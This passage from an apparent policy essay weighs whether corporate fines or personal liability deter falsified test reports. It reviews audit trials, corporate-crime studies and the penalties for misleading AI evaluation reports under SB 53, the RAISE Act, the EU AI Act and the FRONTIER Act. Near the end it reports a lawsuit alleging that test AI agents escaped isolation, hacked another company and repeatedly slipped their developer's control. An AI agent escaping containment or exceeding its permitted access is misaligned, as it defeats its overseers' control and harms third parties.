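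The trial therefore supports the idea that a small penalty can work when detection is likely and lying brings little reward. Van Rooij and Fine's *How to Punish a Corporation* also recommends prioritizing the certainty of punishment over its severity, although the review of corporate studies it discusses found no consistent effect of either. The trial doesn't show that severe penalties are useless, because no group of auditors faced both a severe penalty and a realistic chance of detection.

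The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some measurements were repeated. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could take the higher pay and still accept bribes.

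There is reason for a little caution about the pollution result. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly on the day. Around 30% of factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year, though the rate was similar under both sets of rules. The researchers also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

The trial's findings apply better to outside laboratories than to companies that test their own products. A drug maker that chooses and pays the laboratory for its bioequivalence study creates much the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat factory that hires its own auditor. A regulator could assign the laboratory, charge the drug maker a standard fee and repeat some of the measurements. The regulator can't reassign a carmaker's own engineers. It could still repeat a random share of their tests, but the engineers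 would depend on the company for their pay and promotion.

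## Observational studies: what happened when enforcement changed

Researchers have also studied companies and managers under real laws, inspections and penalties, where the stakes were much higher than the few dollars involved in laboratory experiments. But the penalties were not assigned at random, and nobody knows how many offences went undetected. The studies provide no clear evidence that punishment alone reduces corporate offending, and very little evidence on whether punishing managers works better than fining their companies.

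### The trouble with counting violations

A regulator can record only the violations it finds, so its figures rise when companies cheat more and also when inspectors catch more of the cheating. Suppose 100 companies falsify a report in one year, and the regulator catches 10% of them and records 10 cases. The next year it doubles its inspections, which deters 30 of the companies and raises the detection rate to 20%, so it catches 14 of the remaining 70. Recorded falsification has risen by 40%, although actual falsification has fallen by 30%.

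Inspectors also tend to visit the factories where they expect problems. If they visit the dirtiest factories most often, a researcher comparing factories will find the most violations at the most inspected ones, and may wrongly conclude that inspections cause violations.

For street crime, American researchers can compare police records with a yearly government survey of about 160,000 people. There is no equivalent for corporate crime, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review. The US government's last comprehensive report on white-collar crime, published in 1986, described enforcement actions rather than offences. A survey of victims would probably miss most falsified tests, because a driver can't tell that his car emits 35 times the legal limit.

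### The systematic review

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) give the broadest summary of the evidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, written for the Campbell Collaboration, a publisher of social policy reviews. They searched 41 databases and other sources for studies published before 2012 and found 265 that qualified. Many did not report enough data to calculate effect sizes. About half of the effects the reviewers could calculate concerned environmental offences, and 30% concerned financial ones.

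They averaged the results separately for each type of measure, and for studies of individuals, companies and geographic areas. The table gives their averages for studies that compared people or companies at one point in time. A positive number means the measure was associated with less offending. The numbers are approximately correlations, except where the table gives standard deviations.

| Measure | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
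|---|---|---|
| Laws | Too few studies | 0.02 standard deviations (5 studies); borderline |
| Punishment | 0.03 (11 studies); could be chance | 0.08 (10 studies); could be chance |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | 0.10 (2 studies); significant | −0.06 (18 studies); could be chance |
| | | 0.87 standard deviations (8 studies); significant |
| Several measures combined | 0.10 (5 studies); significant | 0.11 (6 studies); significant |

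Sixteen of the 25 averages they calculated pointed towards deterrence, but only the four marked as significant in the table were clearly different from zero. Three of those four are small. A correlation of 0.11 means differences in enforcement account for little more than 1% of the differences in offending.

The two results for inspections at companies point in opposite directions. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke defiance. A simpler explanation is that some of the studies have the problem described above, in which regulators send inspectors to the companies that already offend the most.

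Simpson and colleagues considered the evidence weak. Most averages rested on fewer than ten studies, and most studies could not rule out other explanations or show that the penalty came before the change in behaviour. Studies that followed the same people or companies over time would help establish that order, but no average of such studies included more than four. Weaker studies also tended to find stronger deterrence. Where the reviewers could make the comparison, this was true of studies without an experimental design, studies of punishment that did not control for other influences, and older studies. In most comparisons, studies that asked people about sanctions or their own offending also found stronger effects than studies that used official records.

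In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues published an updated analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Combined measures again reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended regular inspections that include some education or cooperation, backed by a mix of other measures.

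This fits the theory of responsive regulation, associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator tries persuasion first and moves to harsher measures if that fails. In *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) welcomed the analysis as long overdue but acknowledged that the studies had limits for most of its tests.

The 2014 review's finding about combined measures does not establish that adding prison sentences to corporate fines would reduce falsification. The review put a study in this category if it had merged several forms of enforcement into one score that the reviewers could not separate. For example, a score might add together survey answers about the risk of prosecution and the risk of inspection. Such a score usually contains less random error than a single question, so it can correlate more strongly with offending even if a combination of measures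 works no better than one.

The review also can't compare those two penalties directly, because its "punishment" category combines guilty verdicts, prison and fines, whether they fall on a company or a manager. The table's two columns show whose offending the researchers measured, not whom the authorities punished. The reviewers suggest that punishment may deter financial crime better when it is aimed at companies, because punishment was associated with less offending in the company studies and more in the individual ones. But that compares two groups of studies, many of which used different methods, so it is a poor reason to prefer corporate fines.

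### When American prosecutors turned from people to fines

If personal liability deters misconduct better than corporate fines do, misconduct should have increased when US prosecutors came to rely less on personal liability and more on fines. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* documents that shift. Prosecutions of companies fell by 29% between 2004 and 2014, and in 2018 courts convicted only 99 companies, the lowest number on record. Prosecutors increasingly agreed to defer charges, or bring none, if a company paid and promised to reform. These agreements peaked at 101 in 2015, about ten times as many as in 2005.

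Between 2001 and 2014, prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of the cases that ended in such an agreement. Most of the people they charged were junior employees. Of 414 individuals prosecuted, about 31% went to prison. Total corporate fines rose for most of two decades before falling in 2018.

To find out whether misconduct increased, the researchers used three sources that don't depend directly on prosecutors' decisions:

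- Banks must tell the US Treasury about suspicious transactions. The researchers counted reports that named an insider, such as an employee or director, as a suspect. These rose between 2012 and 2019 at all seven agencies that receive them.
- Customers can complain about financial companies to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Complaints rose between late 2014 and mid-2019 for every product except mortgages.
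- Employees and others can send tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The number of tips rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018.

All three could have increased because people became more willing to report. After the Patriot Act of 2001 extended the duty to report suspicious transactions to stockbrokers, banks also filed many more reports, although their own duties had not changed. The complaints bureau only opened in 2011, so many customers were still learning about it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it recovers in large cases, and well-publicised awards encourage more tips. A suspicious insider may also be a clerk stealing from the bank, rather than someone committing a crime on its behalf.

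The researchers reply that if people had only become more willing to report, complaints about every product should have risen, yet mortgage complaints fell after mid-2016. They also point out that reports of suspicious insiders began to rise in different years at different agencies. These are fair points against the idea that reporting habits explain everything. But mortgage complaints could have fallen because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments, as the researchers acknowledge, and agencies may have tightened their supervision at different times. It is plausible that misconduct rose, but the size of the rise is unknown.

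Even a proven rise would not show that the shift away from personal liability caused it. The policy changed nationally, so no similar group of companies still faced the old penalties. Prosecutions of companies and of individuals declined together, so a company's risk of conviction fell along with its managers'. All three sources deal mainly with finance, where much else changed after the 2008 crisis.

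The researchers also compared repeat and one-time offenders among 272 listed companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. The 51 repeat offenders received average fines of $256 million, compared with $122 million for one-time offenders, but they were much larger companies. As a share of company assets, the average fine was 0.22% for repeat offenders and 16.84% for one-time offenders. Based on the article's figures, a fine of 16% of assets would have cost Volkswagen about $81 billion. Its actual US criminal fine was about 0.6% of assets.

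The article treats this as a sign that fines on large companies are too small to deter them, and Coffee's deterrence trap helps explain why courts don't simply raise the fines. The figures on fines are more convincing than the conclusion about deterrence. A bank with 200,000 employees has far more opportunities to break the law than a company with 200, so it would probably offend more often under any penalty. Prosecutors may also prefer famous targets. The researchers rejected prosecutions as a measure of crime in general because the number depends on what prosecutors choose to pursue. The count of repeat offenders has the same weakness.

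They conclude that prosecutors should pursue guilty individuals and the executives who enable them, and describe their evidence as "crude support" for that view. That description is about right, because their argument rests mainly on the theoretical case for personal liability, and the data are consistent with that case but do not establish it.

### What happened to managers blamed for false accounts

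False accounts are the closest well-studied parallel to false test results, because in both cases a company gives outsiders information that they can't easily check and that a few insiders know is wrong. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Many also lost money on their shares, paid SEC fines or faced restrictions on future work. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences averaging 4.3 years.

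These numbers contradict the common belief that managers in such cases escape unharmed. According to the University of Virginia's Darden business school, newer research by Justin Hopkins also contradicts it. But the numbers apply only to people whom the authorities had caught and named. If the authorities caught one fraud in four, a manager who falsified accounts would face a 23% chance of losing his job over it and a 7% chance of criminal charges.

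In a companion study, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that 585 companies paid an average of only $23.5 million each in legal penalties. They lost far more from damage to their reputations, as sales fell and suppliers and lenders demanded better terms. Reputational losses may be smaller after falsified tests. False accounts directly harm investors and lenders, who then have good reason to avoid the company, whereas much of the harm from an engine's excess emissions falls on people who never bought anything from its maker.

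In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) asked whether managers still gained overall after being caught. They studied misconduct between 2003 and 2015, using SEC fraud cases, shareholder lawsuits, and corrections to published accounts that caused a sharp fall in the share price. For each executive, they estimated the gains from pay, share sales and a higher share price, then subtracted fines, lost earnings and losses on shares after the misconduct was revealed.

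Executives who were caught gained an average of $10 million and lost an average of $26.7 million, but 25.9% of them still made an overall profit. That share was 2.7% in the SEC cases, 24.1% in the lawsuits and 32.1% in the corrections. Those who profited generally owned fewer shares, and only 7% of them had been fired.

Legal penalties can be a small part of what misreporting costs a person. In one SEC case, a chief financial officer charged with accounting fraud lost about $7.1 million on his shares and $400,000 in future earnings, but paid the authorities only $130,000. A test manager who owns few shares would lose much less.

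This finding also implies a limit to what a regulator can achieve through better detection, because raising the probability of punishment can't deter someone whose penalty is smaller than his gain. Amiram and colleagues calculate that slightly more than half of the executives would have expected to profit if the chance of detection were 25%, and that 28% still would have at 95%. Only a larger penalty would deter this last group. Better checks worked in the Gujarat trial despite small penalties, but the trial had also removed most of the reward for lying.

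Amiram and colleagues found that 39% of executives were fired when the misconduct came to light, whereas 93% in the earlier study had lost their jobs. The studies covered different groups over different periods, so the gap doesn't show that employers became that much more lenient. The earlier study covered only people named in enforcement actions and followed them to the end of the proceedings. The later one included many executives whom no regulator had accused and whose companies had only corrected their accounts. It also excluded executives under criminal investigation from its SEC sample, because there was no good way to put a monetary value on prison, the penalty most likely to frighten a senior manager.

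### Making executives sign

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to make it harder for executives to avoid personal responsibility. The Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A month before the Act passed, the SEC had ordered the heads of about 950 of the largest companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or explain why they could not. An executive who has signed the accounts can less easily claim later that someone else was responsible for them, though prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew they were false.

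Investors seem to have learned little from the signatures. Bruce Haslem, who helped study their effect, said that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007). As in the Bayes calculation, investors learn nothing from a signature if honest and dishonest executives all sign. Signing could still make accounts more reliable by frightening some executives into correcting them first, and a study of investors' reactions might not detect that.

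*The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* looks for such corrections in discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' own estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Companies' use of these estimates changed significantly around the time of the SEC's order, mostly because they inflated profits less. The change was largest at companies that had relied heavily on the estimates. There was usually no significant change afterwards. The result is hard to rely on because it held under one method of calculating accruals but not under another.

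Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that accrual-based manipulation declined after the Act, but that companies made more changes to the underlying business to reach their profit targets. A company can, for example, cut research spending just before year-end. The accounts are then literally accurate, so an executive can sign them safely, but they still give a flattering picture. A carmaker could similarly tune an engine for the exact conditions of the official test without using forbidden software.

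Section 404 of the Act, which requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, offers a better comparison because it exempts small companies. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had corrected their accounts, comparing those just above the size limit with those just below it, which are otherwise much alike. They found that the exempt companies were more likely to replace their chief executive. They found no such difference for chief financial officers, who are more directly responsible for the accounts but less visible to the public.

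Pozner and colleagues interpret the dismissals as partly symbolic, a way for a company without the official reassurance of Section 404 to show that it has changed. If they are right, job losses after a scandal are an imperfect measure of personal accountability, because companies don't always dismiss the people most responsible. Their comparison also concerns checks on internal controls, so it doesn't measure the effect of the signatures. There is no good way to isolate that effect, because every listed company had to start certifying at about the same time, shortly after Enron's collapse and as a new body began to supervise auditors.

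### Fines on one plant and reports from the next

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine in a state reduced the rate of violations across that state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect.

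The other mills likely came to think the regulator would punish them too. The finding supports the use of corporate fines and suggests that a fine should not be judged only by how the guilty company behaves afterwards. Hino kept cheating after Volkswagen was caught, which fits poorly with this finding, but a mill, unlike Hino, can improve the next month without confessing to anything.

The mills in the study measured and reported their own discharges, so a fine might have led to cleaner water, false reports, or some of each. The usual defence of such data is that an employee who deliberately falsifies a report risks prison, whereas the mill normally pays only a modest fine for polluting. That may well keep most reports honest. But the defence assumes that personal liability deters falsification, so researchers can't use the same data to prove that it does.

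Later researchers have used independent measurements to check reported pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied China's switch to automatic air-quality monitors, which made it harder for local officials to alter the readings. Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately afterwards and stayed higher, but satellite measurements showed no matching increase, so the earlier figures had evidently been too low. In the United States, many official monitors record particles only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was dirtier on the days when these monitors were off.

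The Chinese case looks like false reporting, and better measurement corrected it. The American readings were probably genuine, but they were taken on unusually clean days. Measuring on unannounced days would address that problem, but a penalty for false statements would not, because nobody made a false statement.

### Rules that name the responsible manager

Since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, provided they prove that the manager failed to take the steps a reasonable person in that position would have taken. They do not have to prove that the manager knew about the breach, so the standard is close to the negligence rule discussed earlier. The requirement to name managers also removes one of the main obstacles in the Volkswagen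 cases, because a document states in advance who was responsible.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest British banks, published an *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* in 2020. Most of the firms it surveyed thought the rules had improved people's behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, since firms often complain about regulations they dislike. But the authority was assessing its own rules, and banks have little reason to tell their supervisor that behaviour has not improved. The evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the rules, and it did not measure how often banks misreported anything.

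Penalties on individuals have been rare. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter. It isn't clear whether penalties are rare because the rules work or because regulators seldom use them. The threat of a penalty may still change how managers keep records and check on their staff, partly as useful supervision and partly as paperwork to protect themselves.

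None of these studies separates the effect of personal liability on falsified test data from that of corporate fines, and no other study appears to do so. Such a study would have to compare similar companies that face the same corporate fine, only some of which have a named manager who is personally liable for the test report. An independent tester would also have to repeat a random sample of the tests from both groups, because no one can tell from the companies' own reports how many are false. A regulator that introduced personal liability in stages, starting with randomly chosen companies, could run this comparison at fairly low cost.

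## Penalties that AI developers face for false evaluation reports

Statutes written for AI developers penalize the company, but not individuals within it, for a misleading evaluation report. The first of these American laws took effect in California in January 2026, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A person who falsifies a report could still go to prison, but only under older laws on fraud and false statements, which don't cover every report.

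### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

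The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, describes two prohibitions in the law. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own framework. Neither prohibition covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

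SB 53's prohibitions don't contain the word "knowingly", which makes them broader than the false-statement offences in federal law. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and reports the six reassuring results but not the four alarming ones. That report violates SB 53 because it is misleading. The prohibitions also cover invented results and careless errors. The exception for honest errors applies only to statements that are both sincere and reasonable, so a manager who sincerely believes a report that nobody checked may not meet the reasonableness requirement.

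The selective report will be the hard case in practice. The developer can reply that the four alarming tests used badly written prompts, or that a human expert had helped the model too much. SB 53 sets no standards for the tests, so there is often no official method for checking the report. If the developer believed this explanation and other specialists could reasonably share that view, the exception protects the report. An email about dropping the failures would be more useful here than in the federal case against the Wilmington Trust executives. It would show that the developer did not act in good faith, so the exception would not apply, whatever an outside expert thought of the method.

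The law is narrow in scope. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The law therefore does not cover a false score on a mathematics test. It probably does not cover a false claim about how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice either, since the advice would usually harm one patient at a time.

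The penalty clause, section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that makes a forbidden statement breaks the law but faces no penalty under this clause. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, so injured customers, rival companies and city prosecutors cannot. The same maximum applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The clause doesn't explain how to count violations, so a report with five misleading passages could be five violations or one. No court has ruled on the question.

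### How the penalties shrank

California's first attempt at such a law was SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The bill originally required developers to certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison, and the person who signed would have faced that penalty. Opponents warned that founders and engineers could go to jail for misjudging an unpredictable technology. Wiener answered that perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest misjudgement would not qualify.

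He was right about the law, but amendments in August 2024 replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties and left no criminal penalties in the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month anyway, then convened the expert group whose recommendations led to SB 53.

SB 53 never had a perjury clause, but legislators weakened the bill in other ways. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to address opponents' concerns cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

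The last two changes may matter as much as the cut in the maximum penalty. In Becker's terms, the lower cap reduced F, the size of the penalty, while dropping the audits and the protection for contractors reduced p, the chance of being caught. Contractors carry out some evaluations, so a few of the people best placed to notice a false result now have less protection if they report it. The good-faith exception is easier to defend. Without it, a developer could owe a penalty for a careful statement that later research proved wrong, and developers would have reason to say as little as possible.

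### What $1 million is worth

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million a year. The leading developers are far bigger. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $5 billion in August. At that rate, the maximum penalty is less than 0.02% of annual revenue.

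These figures only give a sense of scale, because revenue isn't the gain from a lie. Becker's condition is the better test. Even if California caught and fully punished every misleading report, a $1 million penalty would deter only lies worth less than $1 million to the company. At a 10% chance of punishment, it would deter only lies worth less than $100,000. Releasing a leading model one week earlier is almost certainly worth more than that. The penalty can still have some effect through the publicity of a lawsuit and through employees who don't want to break the law, but the amount alone is too low to explain honest reporting by a large developer.

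### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York also lowered the penalties in its RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, with maximums of $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also has a statute, SB 315, which congressional sponsors of a federal bill describe as closely related to the California and New York laws.

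The European Union's AI Act instead ties the maximum fine to the company's turnover. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with turnover of $5 billion, 3% is $150 million, or 150 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

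| Law | Duty | Mental state | Maximum | Who is liable | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's framework | No proof of knowledge required; exception for good-faith, reasonable statements | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developer | 1 January 2026 |
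| RAISE Act (New York) | Broadly as in SB 53 | Broadly as in SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developer | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the Commission | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Provider of the model | Commission can fine from 2 August 2026 |
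| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | No inaccurate statements or false impressions in a transparency report | Knowledge; same exception as SB 53 | $1 million per violation per day | Frontier developer of any size | Not enacted |

The EU rule has an advantage over American false-statement law because it covers incomplete information. If the Commission asks a developer for all ten of its test results and receives only six, the developer has supplied incomplete information, even if all six are true. But the rule mainly concerns what a provider tells the Commission. To be penalized, a misleading passage in a public report would have to breach some other duty, such as the duty to evaluate the most powerful models properly.

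None of the four measures provides for a fine or prison sentence against a manager who falsifies an evaluation report. Nor do SB 53 or the federal bill require an executive of the developer to sign the report on a new model, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for company accounts. A prosecutor who wanted to charge an individual would have to find out who wrote, approved or altered the misleading passage, which took years at Volkswagen.

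### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It forbids a frontier developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or to convey a false impression in the report it publishes with a new model, on any subject the report must cover. These subjects include each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results and the use of outside evaluators.

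The words about false impressions would cover the developer that reported only six of its ten tests, and would avoid the gap that *Thompson* left for misleading but true statements. But the bill is weaker than SB 53 in that prosecutors or regulators would have to prove knowledge, so a careless report would go unpunished. The bill also copies the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would rarely matter because the developer must already have known that the statement was inaccurate. The exception might protect a deliberate simplification, such as a rounded figure, or a description kept vague to avoid revealing how to carry out a dangerous test.

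The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If a false report stays on a developer's website for 200 days, the maximum might be $200 million. For a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day, the penalty would equal around 7% of revenue for as long as the report stayed up. The developer would argue that it broke the law only once, on the day it published, and the bill doesn't settle whether a false statement "continues". The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had chosen to receive reports under the Act.

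A separate penalty of $10,000 a day applies to false information in a large developer's annual registration. It requires no proof that the developer knew the information was false, but the registration contains only details such as the company's name, address, owners and contacts.

The bill would also require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The developer would then have to tell the department how it had responded, and a material misrepresentation or omission in that response would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a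 day. The text doesn't specify whether the developer must have known about the misrepresentation or omission for this penalty to apply.

The bill requires the verification organisation's lead partner to sign a certification that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, but it requires no signature from the developer. The section that forbids the organisation from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting a material fact sets a fine only for developers. A dishonest verifier would risk losing its licence. It would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless a victim or a victim's family could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

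The bill's heaviest penalties are for violating a suspension order, not for false reporting. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the penalty for violating the order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Wilful violations would be crimes. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate it, so a manager could presumably face charges. A false report would not in itself be grounds for suspension. Volkswagen made its first admission after regulators threatened to withhold certificates for its next cars, but the bill contains no equivalent threat for an AI developer that only misleads regulators.

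The bill might still expose individuals to prison indirectly. Audits, incident reports and answers to verifiers would go to a federal department, and a knowing lie in any of them could fall under section 1001, the general false-statement offence. Today most of the equivalent documents go to state offices or the public.

### Would the federal bill replace the state laws?

Section 9 of the bill, as introduced, would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it meant. Laws that apply to everyone, including ordinary consumer-protection law, would remain in force.

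The sponsors no longer agree on this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package of AI bills ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats won the House in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

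Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the House doesn't pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and must be reintroduced.

Under Trahan's version, someone would have to decide whether SB 53 is more protective than the federal law, which Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists among the open questions. The answer isn't obvious for false statements, because SB 53 is stricter in not requiring proof of knowledge but milder in having no daily penalty.

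### California's suit against OpenAI

The first large case over a developer's statements about its testing relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The case arose from a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

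The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with assurances of three kinds:

- that it had appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products;
- that it monitored its models robustly, and ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight;
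- that its test environments were secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage.

According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

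Bonta accuses OpenAI of deception about the conditions under which it ran its tests, not of inventing a result. Outsiders can check those conditions even less easily than a score, because someone else can repeat an evaluation on the released model, but nobody outside the company can now verify whether anyone was monitoring the agents in June.

The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A "fraudulent" practice is easier to prove than ordinary fraud, because the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but the state could argue that a misleading statement about safeguards also broke that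 law, since a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice.

California had two practical reasons to lead with the older law, though they may not have been its actual reasons. Under that law, the state doesn't have to prove that the assurances were about catastrophic risk in the technical sense, with 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. It can also seek two remedies that SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the practices it is suing over.

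The state is seeking civil penalties too. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can find many violations in a single case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted each reader as a violation, a misleading sentence that millions of customers read could cost far more under this law than under SB 53.

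OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. But Bonta served a subpoena in September, and his office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. According to the complaint, the company responded with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

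The complaint names two OpenAI entities and no individuals, but it also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets the state add people or companies later. In a June 2026 suit over the safety of ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation among the remedies. That case concerns harm to users, not evaluation reports, but it shows that a state can try to hold an executive personally liable under ordinary consumer law even though the AI statutes provide no way to do so.

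### When general fraud law applies

Which of the older federal laws could apply to a false evaluation report depends mostly on who received it.

A knowing and material lie in an evaluation report given to a federal body can be a crime under section 1001, even if no law required the report. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court applied section 1001 to a man who had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, though he had no obligation to contact it. The matter only has to fall within the agency's official functions. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so section 1001 very probably covers results that a developer volunteers to it.

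The first of two remaining difficulties is materiality. A developer could argue that a body which only gives advice makes no decisions that a lie could influence. Prosecutors would answer that the centre decides which dangers to test for and what to tell other agencies, and that a false result could affect both decisions. Courts would probably accept that answer because they have read materiality broadly.

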